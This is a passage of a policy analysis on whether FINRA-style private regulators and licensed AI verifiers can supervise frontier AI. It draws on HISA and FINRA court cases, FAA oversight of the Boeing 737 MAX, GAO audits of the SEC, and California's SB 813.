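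The Supreme Court has so far avoided the question. It paused the Fifth Circuit's ruling on October 28, 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. On June 30, 2025, it vacated the ruling and sent the case back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective*. It did the same with the Sixth and Eighth Circuit cases, and told all three courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided.

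That case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company calculates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the company's figures to set what telephone companies must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review anything it does afresh. The company must follow the FCC's rules and makes no policy. Its figures have no legal effect until the FCC has had a chance to revise them. They count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, so the ruling suggests that deemed approval is acceptable where the agency has a real opportunity to object.

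The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both kept their positions after the decision. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the act again in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, reasoning that Congress's amendment had eased the constitutional concerns. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit again struck down HISA's enforcement powers, reasoning that a body that conducts searches and files lawsuits is nothing like one that does calculations. It then put its ruling on hold. As of July, the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again. In August, the government and HISA asked the Supreme Court to take the Fifth Circuit case.

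### Expulsion before review

FINRA has lost a narrower case of this kind. In 2022, one of its hearing panels ruled that Alpine Securities, a brokerage, should be expelled for mistreating customers, and ordered it to stop the misconduct. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of disobeying the order to stop and opened a faster proceeding, in which any expulsion would take effect immediately. An expelled brokerage cannot deal in securities with the public, so Alpine could have gone out of business before the SEC reviewed its case.

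In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA's power to expel a member before the SEC reviews the decision violated the private nondelegation doctrine. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had passed, but it allowed FINRA to continue the proceeding. The court ruled only on temporary relief and did not hold that FINRA's other penalties need advance approval.

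For an AI developer, the nearest thing to expulsion may be an order not to release a model. If an appeal automatically paused the order, the developer could release the model before the appeal was decided, making the appeal pointless, especially if the developer published the weights. If nothing paused the order, a private body could keep a model off the market for most of its useful life. A statute could let the private body block a release for a few days, during which the agency would have to adopt the order as its own or let it lapse. The agency would need testers ready to examine the evidence that quickly. Fines are less urgent and could wait until the appeal ends.

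### What the president controls

Some bodies that the law calls private are part of the government for constitutional purposes. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was one of them, because Congress had created it by a special law to serve public aims and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. By that test, the PCAOB is part of the government. The Fifth Circuit found that HISA is not, because its founders incorporated it in Delaware before the act passed and it chooses its own directors.

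The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how the people who run a government body are appointed. The president must nominate the most senior officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress can let a department head appoint lesser ones. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that the SEC could appoint the PCAOB's members. But the SEC could remove them only for serious misconduct or neglect, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause too. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control, so it struck down the PCAOB members' layer.

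On June 29, 2026, the Court removed the other kind of protection at the FTC. *Trump v. Slaughter* held, six to three, that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, and it overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court reasoned that the president must be able to remove subordinates who exercise the president's power, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. That reasoning almost certainly applies to the SEC and FERC. The Federal Reserve kept its independence, as the title of Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* indicates, but an AI agency that investigates and punishes companies could hardly count on the same treatment.

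After *Slaughter*, giving a power to the parent agency largely means giving it to the president. A president who wanted a different PCAOB could replace the SEC's commissioners, and the new commissioners could replace the PCAOB's board the same day. FINRA is harder for a president to control, because the SEC needs cause to remove a governor, but the SEC could still rewrite FINRA's rules or cancel its penalties. In AI, a president could help a favored developer by having the agency overturn a penalty on appeal, or hurt another developer by having the agency prosecute it directly.

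The private nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to make the final decision, so interference is hard to prevent. A statute can still make it visible by requiring the private body to publish its findings about a model before the agency rules on the penalty, and by requiring the agency to give written reasons that a court can review. The agency could then cancel a fine, but the testers' findings would already be public.

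### The constitutional minimum

These cases allow a new private regulator to take one of two forms. It can be private in name but part of the government for constitutional purposes, like the PCAOB, with properly appointed members who are accountable to the president. Or it can be truly private, if the parent agency controls how it uses government power. The table applies to the second form.

| Power of the parent agency | Does the Constitution require it? |
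|---|---|
| Final say over rules, including policy choices | Yes; the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits agreed |
| Fresh review of penalties | Almost certainly; even the courts most favorable to HISA relied on it |
| Review before a firm is expelled | Probably, after *Alpine* |
| Control over investigations, charges and lawsuits as they happen | Yes in the Fifth Circuit; the Sixth accepts control through rules and later review |
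| Prosecuting firms directly | Not by itself, but it counts in the Fifth Circuit |
| Withdrawing the license or removing directors | Not by itself, but it counts in the Fifth Circuit |
| Choosing the board | No |
| Approving the budget | No, though it counted in *Consumers' Research* |
| Inspecting the private body's files | No court in these cases has required it |

The table's rows on the board and the budget reflect an argument that Texas lost. Texas pointed out that the FTC neither appoints HISA's board nor approves its budget. The Fifth Circuit agreed that this was a difference from *Consumers' Research* but thought the FTC's final say over rules mattered more.

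The Constitution comes closer to requiring conflict-of-interest rules. The horsemen also claimed that HISA let people regulate their own competitors, which *Carter Coal* forbids. The claim failed because the act bars certain people from the board, including those with a financial interest in the horses, and the plaintiffs could not prove that any member had a forbidden interest. An AI regulator whose voting members held shares in one developer would be much easier to challenge.

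A statute could satisfy every court that has ruled so far by requiring the agency's approval before the private body issues a subpoena, brings a charge or sues. In HISA's case, that would be a lot of work, since its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. But a body with a dozen members might open only a few investigations a year, so the agency could read each request properly.

Almost everything in the table restrains a private body that does too much. Little of it addresses leniency or inaction, because a regulator that ignores violations is not using government power. A regulator could therefore meet every constitutional requirement and still let unsafe models through. The most important tools against leniency and inaction are inspection, budgets and board appointments, which the Constitution largely leaves to Congress.

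### Would a FINRA for AI be constitutional?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, takes the case for delegation seriously but calls it incomplete. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), gives the familiar arguments that government has little AI expertise compared with developers and that its procedures are too slow. He adds that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government alone. However, he says audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

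Supporters want a private body because the government cannot judge frontier models well, but the courts accept such a body only if the government can overrule it. The two are legally compatible because the Sixth Circuit asked what the FTC could do rather than what it had done. An agency with full legal authority and few technical staff would probably pass that test, even if it approved nearly everything.

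The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market litigation group, objects more broadly that FINRA is itself unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA examines firms and enforces federal law, yet its officials are not appointed as the Appointments Clause requires. On this view, "the presidency can't be privatized," so a model based on FINRA fails however closely the SEC supervises it.

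Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Berry (2026) takes the same position on HISA's directors in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. Reason Foundation's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* sets out the test these critics favor, which is whether a person has a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law, even if the person's employer is private. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view in a 2007 opinion.

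Defenders can answer that the Fifth Circuit, the court least friendly to HISA, rejected this claim. It held that *Lebron* determines who is part of the government, and that the critics' test applies only to people already in it. The court added that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from escaping the Appointments Clause by handing everything to a private company. Mark Thomas's version of a FINRA for AI seems designed with that doctrine in mind. As Morgan quotes it, the supervising agency could "direct or veto" the private body's actions, and members could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

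The defenders have the stronger argument under current law. That may change. The Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could adopt the 2007 opinion's approach, and the Court has just shown in *Slaughter* how much it values presidential control. A win for the critics would harm a new AI body less than it would harm FINRA, which would have to replace its governors and perhaps revisit old decisions. Congress could have the agency's head appoint the AI body's board from the start, as the SEC does with the PCAOB, but the body would then lose much of the independence that made a private regulator attractive.

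### Certificates that bind nobody

Voluntary certification avoids most of these problems. A verifier that tests a model at the developer's request and publishes its opinion uses no government power. The developer can ignore the opinion or never ask for one. A government that only lists verifiers it considers competent gives them no authority.

This helps California's voluntary scheme under SB 813, as does the fact that the private nondelegation doctrine limits only federal laws. But states have their own versions of the doctrine, and the ban on letting companies regulate their competitors rests partly on the guarantee of due process, which also binds states.

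A certificate matters legally when the government ties a benefit to it, such as protection from lawsuits or the right to sell to federal agencies, because the verifier then decides who gets that benefit. In *Cospito v. Heckler* (1984), a psychiatric hospital had lost its private accreditation, and with it federal health funding. The appeals court in Philadelphia found no unlawful delegation, because a public official could fully review the accreditor's decisions. An AI law that rewards certification should likewise let a developer ask the agency directly for the benefit when a verifier refuses to certify it.

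A system may not count as voluntary even if people formally agree to join it. Trainers and racetracks must agree to follow HISA's rules to take part in the races it covers, and the Fifth Circuit treated this forced agreement as an injury that gave the horsemen the right to sue. FBT Gibbons notes that courts have yet to decide whether such consent waives constitutional rights. If the only pressure on AI developers came from insurers refusing to cover uncertified models, that pressure would be private and the Constitution would probably place few limits on it. But a developer that depended on federal contracts could argue that its agreement was also forced if every such contract required a certificate.

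## Why parent agencies leave their powers unused or use them too much

A parent agency can have every power the courts require and still seldom use some of them. GAO found in *Securities Regulation* (2012) that the SEC regularly reviewed FINRA's proposed rules but did little or nothing to oversee its governance and executive pay. SEC officials said they had limited resources and had focused on the programs they thought mattered most to investors. Another reason is probably that the SEC must act on proposed rules by a legal deadline, while nobody inspects FINRA's governance unless the SEC decides to.

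Agencies underuse their powers mainly because they know less and have fewer staff than the private body, depend on it to do the work, and expect more blame for disruption than for inaction. All four problems affected the FAA's supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both had new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

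The FAA had approved the MAX in March 2017 with a great deal of help from Boeing. Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, Boeing chose the employees who approved its designs for the FAA. They stayed on Boeing's payroll and answered to its managers, so Boeing was in effect its own private regulator. For each new plane, the FAA decides which approvals to make itself, and it can delegate more to the manufacturer as the work proceeds.

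Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA first heard about it. It had designed the system for rare high-speed maneuvers, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Some FAA test pilots knew about the changes, but key engineers assessing the plane's safety did not. The officials responsible for pilot training did not know either, and they agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

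*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. One weakness in that process was the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing models such as the 737 MAX, which was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967.

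The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture, and argues that the rules are at fault if an aircraft model can comply with them and still crash twice in five months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's main factors, which include a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA. Boeing did not tell the FAA about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

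Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. It found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests when the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

Capture may explain why the FAA trusted Boeing so much, but ignorance alone could have led to much the same result. The FAA had the power to examine MCAS directly, but it chose what to examine partly based on what Boeing told it, and Boeing had made MCAS sound unimportant. An AI agency would have the same problem if, after private auditors had tested a model, its developer gave it new tools or further training and described the change as minor.

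### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to it. The FAA can't delegate its review of a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must approve each new employee whom a company selects to act on the agency's behalf. Managers may not interfere with those employees' work.

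These provisions mostly address the FAA's lack of information. It was less certain that the FAA could use the information. Two months after the act passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General was still unsure whether the agency's oversight of Boeing could identify future high-risk problems. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The head of the FAA, Mike Whitaker, told senators that June that the agency had been too hands-off with Boeing and had relied too much on paperwork audits. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about the act's rules on design. But the FAA had always had the power to inspect Boeing's factories, and by Whitaker's account it had not used that power enough.

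### Forty people and a budget of $15 million

The staff who supervise a private regulator are usually far fewer than the people they supervise.

| Parent agency's team | Staff | People supervised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA office overseeing Boeing, 2021 | 47 | About 1,500 Boeing employees acting for the FAA | 1 to 32 |
| SEC team overseeing FINRA, 2016 | About 40 | 3,812 FINRA employees (2026 budget) | 1 to 95 |

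The FAA office's size comes from World of Aviation, and the SEC team's from JD Supra's *Watching the Detectives*. The SEC ratio is rough because it combines figures from different years. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists budgeted headcounts of 3,736 to 4,382 for the years 2021 to 2026, so the ratio would be around 1 to 100 in any of those years if the SEC team had stayed the same size.

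A parent agency can reasonably have far fewer examiners than the private regulator it oversees. If the SEC had as many examiners as FINRA, it would have little need for FINRA. But a small team has to choose what to examine, and a few departures can leave it without anyone who understands a subject. GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees in May and June 2025, after large staff cuts, and 33 of them said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or expertise with them.

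The budget gap is smaller but still large. FINRA budgeted $808 million for its regulatory operations in 2026. The SEC has asked for $468.5 million for its examinations division in fiscal 2027, less than in 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). That money also has to pay for examining thousands of investment advisers and funds that FINRA does not oversee.

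The closest thing the United States has to an expert parent agency for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and argued that this was too little for it to do its assigned work properly. That budget is a little over 1 percent of FINRA's operating budget. If a thorough recheck of one frontier model cost $3 million, five a year would use up CAISI's entire budget.

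Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, and the White House science director has agreed that it could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even with more money, hiring would be hard. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer even to median AI talent. A private regulator could pay more, which is one of its attractions, but its staff would then probably understand the models better than their government supervisors.

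### Relying on the body you supervise

An agency that is short of staff tends to hand over more work, and then finds it harder to act against whoever does that work. The SEC, for example, had too few examiners for investment advisers, which have no equivalent of FINRA. The SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)* recounts that Congress would not fully fund the examination program and that the industry opposed a self-regulatory body for advisers. Large asset managers also opposed using outside auditors. So in 2016 Marc Wyatt, who ran the SEC's examinations, moved many of its brokerage examiners to advisers and left more of the brokerage work to FINRA. Earlier directors had considered this and rejected it.

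In *Inside the National Exam Program in 2016*, Wyatt (2016) said that the SEC would be "somewhat more dependent" on FINRA, and he tried to compensate by setting up the team that inspects FINRA. Relying more on FINRA was reasonable for an agency with about 1,000 examination staff and more than 28,000 firms and other bodies to examine. But it meant that the SEC would examine fewer brokerages itself and have less to compare with FINRA's findings. FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of its roughly 3,200 member firms in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), and the SEC could not easily take those over.

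It is also awkward for an agency to criticize a body it approved and relied on, because exposing serious failures there exposes the agency's own poor supervision. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the MAX, and if they did, this may be why.

### Blame for acting and for not acting

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding the plane would have immediately disrupted airlines and angered Boeing, while nobody could know whether another crash would happen before the fix was ready. Even after the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX only after most other countries had.

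Officials can wrongly leave their powers unused without being corrupt. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a product has a fatal flaw. Halting the product will certainly bring complaints, and the official will lose 1 unit of reputation. The official would lose 30 units in a disaster, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 units, and waiting looks better to the official. But if a disaster would harm the public 1,000 times as much as a delay, the public's expected harm from waiting is 20 times the harm from halting. Private regulators can also see that officials are reluctant to act, which weakens any threat of a penalty.

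The incentive reverses after a scandal. Officials who have just taken the blame for trusting a private body want to approve its decisions themselves, and Congress gives them new powers to do so.

### How the SEC took over more of self-regulation

The SEC's powers over private regulators have grown a great deal since the 1930s, a change legal scholars call the "federalization" of self-regulation. Frazier's Cato Institute paper, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), traces it from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door that it hoped never to use. The Maloney Act took the same approach to brokers outside the exchanges.

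In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress made more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change their rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly. The SEC informally pressured the private bodies as well. According to Frazier, the private body keeps its experts and does most of the daily work, but the government increasingly decides the rules.

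Frazier objects mainly that this brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It can also weaken expertise, although that is harder to show. Specialists have less reason to spend months drafting a standard if they expect officials who know less to rewrite it. A private body that needs approval for everything may also start proposing only what it knows the agency will accept.

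Defenders of the SEC's control can point out that without it, stock exchanges fixed the minimum commissions that their members charged investors. This practice benefited the members and lasted until 1975. The odd-eighths affair came later, when the SEC already had strong powers, and it shows that those powers were not enough when the SEC failed to look for misconduct. Frazier accepts that some federalization was justified, because a private body that can expel a firm from its industry has too much power to go unsupervised.

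Both sides have a point, but Frazier's history does not measure how much slower or less expert FINRA has become. Most rule changes now take effect when the private bodies file them, so federal control does not always mean a long wait. In 2012, decades after Congress had expanded the SEC's powers, GAO still found that the SEC had barely examined some parts of FINRA. The SEC had considerable control over the content of FINRA's rules but knew much less about how FINRA was run. An AI agency could easily repeat this by assigning its few experts to the wording of test standards and leaving nobody to check the tests.

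Frazier proposes using different procedures for different decisions. Private experts could update technical standards continuously, while a decision to block a model's release would need prompt government review, with deadlines set by statute. This seems like the right remedy for delay, provided the agency has enough staff to meet the deadlines, but it does not address an agency that never starts an inspection.

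### GAO's audits of the SEC

Section 964 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires GAO to audit the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. It lists ten areas to cover, including governance, executive pay, funding and examinations of member firms. The first four audits show fairly well what outside scrutiny can achieve.

In 2012, GAO found that governance and pay had been neglected and that neither the SEC nor FINRA went back to check whether FINRA's existing rules worked. It recommended that the SEC press FINRA to review those rules and adopt a complete risk-management framework for deciding which risks to examine. The SEC wrote to FINRA in April 2013, and FINRA began reviewing its old rules in 2014. The SEC did not approve a complete framework until September 2018, more than six years after the audit.

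GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2015) found that the SEC had inspected all ten areas listed in section 964. But the SEC had no specific goals for its oversight of FINRA, no formal procedure for recording why it chose some inspections over others, and no assessment of whether staff shortages might hinder its oversight. It later fixed all three problems. The third audit, GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2018), found that SEC examinations since fiscal 2015 had again covered all ten areas.

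The fourth audit, in 2021, found that the SEC had no documented procedure for deciding which of the deficiencies it found at FINRA, and which of FINRA's responses, to track, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Needs to Improve Oversight of FINRA* (2021). Without such a procedure, a problem that inspectors have found can go uncorrected because nobody follows it up.

The SEC eventually carried out the recommendations from 2012 and 2015, and the list in section 964 seems to have pushed it to examine subjects it had ignored. But the audits mostly test whether the SEC has sound procedures, not whether FINRA misses misconduct. Emily Gordy, a former FINRA enforcement official quoted in InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, pointed out that the 2021 audit did not identify a gap in FINRA's examinations of brokerages. For AI, Congress should have GAO examine some actual cases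 too. Three years is also too long between audits when developers replace their models every few months. A yearly audit would be better, with a public list of recommendations the agency has not yet carried out.

### Making the agency inspect, explain and listen

A fixed inspection schedule turns an optional power into a duty. By 2015, the SEC had stopped inspecting FINRA's district offices on a fixed schedule and instead chose them by risk, using data such as the number of high-risk firms in each district. This saves effort if the agency knows where the risks are. But the FAA did not know that MCAS was a serious risk, so inspectors sent to look at known risks might well have missed it. A safer law would require a minimum number of inspections and let the agency choose further ones by risk.

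The statute has to set the minimum number of inspections, because agencies drop their own plans when they are busy. GAO found in 2012 that the SEC had inspected FINRA's advertising and arbitration programs less often than it had planned. Even a legal minimum can lead to quick, shallow inspections done only to meet the count. Wyatt warned that the number of examinations is a poor measure of success, since an examination might be a brief check of a small firm or might take months. The law should therefore also specify what an inspection must include, such as a new test of the model.

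Some powers, such as suspending a private regulator, can't be used on a schedule. For these, the law can require the agency to explain why it did not act. Without that requirement, an agency can usually stay silent, because American courts rarely review decisions not to enforce the law. The Supreme Court set out the presumption against such review in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The Department of Transportation already has a similar duty when it receives a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The department has 90 days to say whether it will adopt the recommendation and to give reasons if it refuses.

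An AI agency could have a similar duty to respond whenever a recheck finds a danger that the private auditors missed. A 30-day deadline would be more suitable than 90 days, and details that would help an attacker could go in a confidential version. Agencies may respond with stock phrases, but even a vague refusal records who made the decision and when, which makes inaction riskier for the official who signs it.

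The duty to publish must also be in the statute. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. If the reports are right, an agency that publishes only by choice can be ordered to stop at any time.

Whistleblowers can alert an agency to problems it doesn't know to ask about. They gave information to both congressional inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, but the Senate committee began hearing from them only in April 2019, weeks after the second crash. Federal protection for aviation whistleblowers had mainly covered employees of airlines and their contractors, and the 2020 act extended it to manufacturers' employees. That might encourage them to speak up earlier, but only if they recognize that a design is dangerous.

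In AI, the private regulator's own staff would need whistleblower protection as much as the developers' employees do. A tester whose boss has softened a finding to please a client is in the best position to report it. The tester should be able to tell the parent agency without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The tester should also be able to go to an inspector general or Congress, in case agency officials prefer to ignore the problem.

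## Powers over licensed AI verifiers in laws and bills

California's SB 813 is the first US law that lets a state designate private AI verifiers. A state agency will choose the verifiers and can dismiss them, but the law does not expressly let it inspect their work. Ohio's HB 628 would give the state attorney general more control over verifiers and make their certificates far more valuable to developers. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. The EU AI Act has the most complete set of powers, but they apply to private assessors called notified bodies, which do not assess frontier models.

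| | California SB 813 | Ohio HB 628 | Great American AI Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026 | Bill in a House committee | Discussion draft | Law; rules on notified bodies apply since August 2025 |
| Who licenses | Government Operations Agency | Attorney general | CAISI | National authorities |
| Rule approval | Agency considers proposed methods when a verifier applies | Attorney general approves a plan and can reject later changes | CAISI sets standards of practice | Notified bodies apply the act's own requirements |
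| Inspection | No express power | No express power, but license fees can pay for audits of verifiers | CAISI reviews audit results | Authorities monitor notified bodies and can demand their files |
| Board appointment | None; independence criteria | None; conflict-of-interest rules | None; conflict-of-interest rules | None; independence rules |
| Funding control | Clients may pay market rates, but not according to results | Verifiers must report their funding sources | Developers hire the verifier | Clients pay the notified body |
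| License withdrawal | Agency can suspend or terminate after weighing six matters | Attorney general must revoke on any of five grounds | CAISI can suspend, revoke or discipline | Authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw; the European Commission can step in |
| Effect of a pass | An audit is relevant in court but not conclusive | Presumption against liability | Helps show compliance with the act | Some systems need one before sale |

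None of the four laws and bills lets a government choose a verifier's directors. That matters less when several verifiers compete, because the agency can drop a badly run one.

### Can California inspect its verifiers?

SB 813 requires an applicant seeking to become a verifier to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The Government Operations Agency must consider, at a minimum, how well the applicant can assess AI risks, whether its staff have enough expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for its own verifiers.

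Each verifier proposes its own measures, and the law, unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, does not set a level of safety that a model has to meet. Two verifiers could therefore assess the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

The agency will learn about a designated verifier's work mainly from a yearly report. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires the report to summarize the verifier's standards and methods and to describe changes to the information in its application and to any governance policies or funding that affect its independence. The verifier need not report which models it assessed, what it found or whether the developers fixed anything. A verifier that weakened a test a month after filing its report could wait 11 months to tell the agency. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the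 agency takes until its deadline of January 1, 2028 to write the criteria, no report will arrive before 2029.

Verifiers can also redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years, but no provision entitles the agency to see it.

The law does not expressly let the agency read a verifier's test records, visit its offices or repeat its tests. The closest provision requires applicants to submit any documents the agency needs to check their applications. The SEC has far more access to FINRA, whose records it can examine at any time.

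The agency may be able to create a power of inspection for itself. The law's list of designation criteria is a minimum, so the agency could designate only verifiers that agree in advance to open their files. It could also argue that it needs those files to do its job. Before deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation, it must be able to consider six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
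- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

An agency can hardly judge whether a verifier's documentation is adequate without reading it. But a verifier might object that the legislature listed what verifiers must submit and did not mention inspection. The legislature could have settled the question by adding a sentence on inspection to the statute.

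The agency will also need money and staff to supervise verifiers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state charge verifiers fees to cover its costs, but the enacted law has no fee provision and appropriates no money. Unless the legislature provides funding, the agency will have to work within its existing budget and would probably skip inspections first.

SB 813 lets a company pay its own verifier at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report but doesn't stop the company from hiring another verifier after an unfavorable one, which was the main weakness of the client-paid audits in Gujarat.

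In court, the fact that a developer had an audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. Oddly, this provision concerns whether an audit took place, not how the model performed. A developer that ignored a damning audit could still point out that it had commissioned one, though the injured person's lawyers would presumably ask what the audit found.

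### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

The original bill offered developers much more legal protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

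The committee gave the example of a self-driving car company that buys certified software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. Under the bill, the only penalty would have been that the certifier could lose its designation. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients.

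The attorney general's powers over the certifiers had gaps. The attorney general would have had to judge whether an applicant's plan would reduce risks to an acceptable level but could not have modified it. Certifiers would have audited their own independence. A coalition of advocacy groups complained that the attorney general seemed obliged to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. The bill's sponsor, the group Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

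Business groups opposed the bill too, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce said the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers, and it objected to excluding industry from the certifying organizations. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies.

| Version | Who would supervise verifiers | What an audit or certificate would do for a developer |
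|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeat injury and damage claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | Create a presumption of due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| June 2026 | A new standards commission | No stated effect in court |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence |

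The presumption disappeared when lawmakers replaced the attorney general with a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to digests of successive versions collected by CalMatters. As of June 2026, the bill would have given the commission seven members and had it write two kinds of standards, a minimum standard for whether a system complied with state law and an advanced standard for whether it went well beyond that. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

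The enacted law also drops the commission. It keeps the working groups and gives the remaining tasks to an existing agency. The agency must consider existing standards, instead of writing its own, and align its criteria with them where practicable. This is close to what TechNet asked for. Some summaries are out of date, including GovBuddy's overview, which still describes the commission.

Dropping the liability shield was probably right for a new scheme. A careless verifier can do much less damage if its certificate does not block an injured person's lawsuit. But developers now have less reason to hire a verifier, and the agency could end up supervising very few audits.

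The enacted law also dropped two provisions of the 2025 version, and these losses are harder to defend. Under the 2025 version, a designation would have expired after three years, so a certifier would have had to justify itself again even if the attorney general had ignored it. The enacted law sets no expiration date. The 2025 version also required every applicant to explain how it would deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malicious persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The enacted law lists no specific dangers, so a California verifier could specialize in hiring software and never test a frontier model for catastrophic risks.

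### A registry in California and compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, along with SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Designation under SB 813 is meant to identify auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, while the registry covers auditors more broadly.

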